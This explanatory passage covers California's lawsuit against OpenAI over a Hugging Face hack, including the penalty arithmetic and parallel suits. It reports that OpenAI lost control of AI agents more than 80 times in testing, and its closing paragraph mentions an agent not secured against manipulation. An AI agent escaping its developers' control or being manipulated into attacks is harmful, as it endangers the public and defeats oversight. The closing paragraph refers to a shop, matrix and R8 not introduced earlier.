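Bonta speaks of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which isn't the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also points to the reports and safeguards OpenAI has produced since July.

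No court had ruled on either claim when the suit became public. The nuisance claim seems more novel, because a judge would have to treat a way of testing software as a harm to the public. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional and depends on what OpenAI promised and what it knew.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is asking for court orders that could change how the company tests its models.

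At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, but over ChatGPT, which they allege hurts children and deceives adults, for example with dangerous medical advice. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also mentions a suit by British Columbia, which alleges that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. These suits would decide little about how to test an agent.

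The California case could discourage companies from keeping honest files, since the state is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. But the state also faults OpenAI for a lack of transparency, and a thin file would make it harder for the shop to show that it had taken care. The shop would be safer limiting its public claims to what the matrix supports than writing less down. Since R8 is marked "not met", it shouldn't tell customers that its agent is secure against manipulation.
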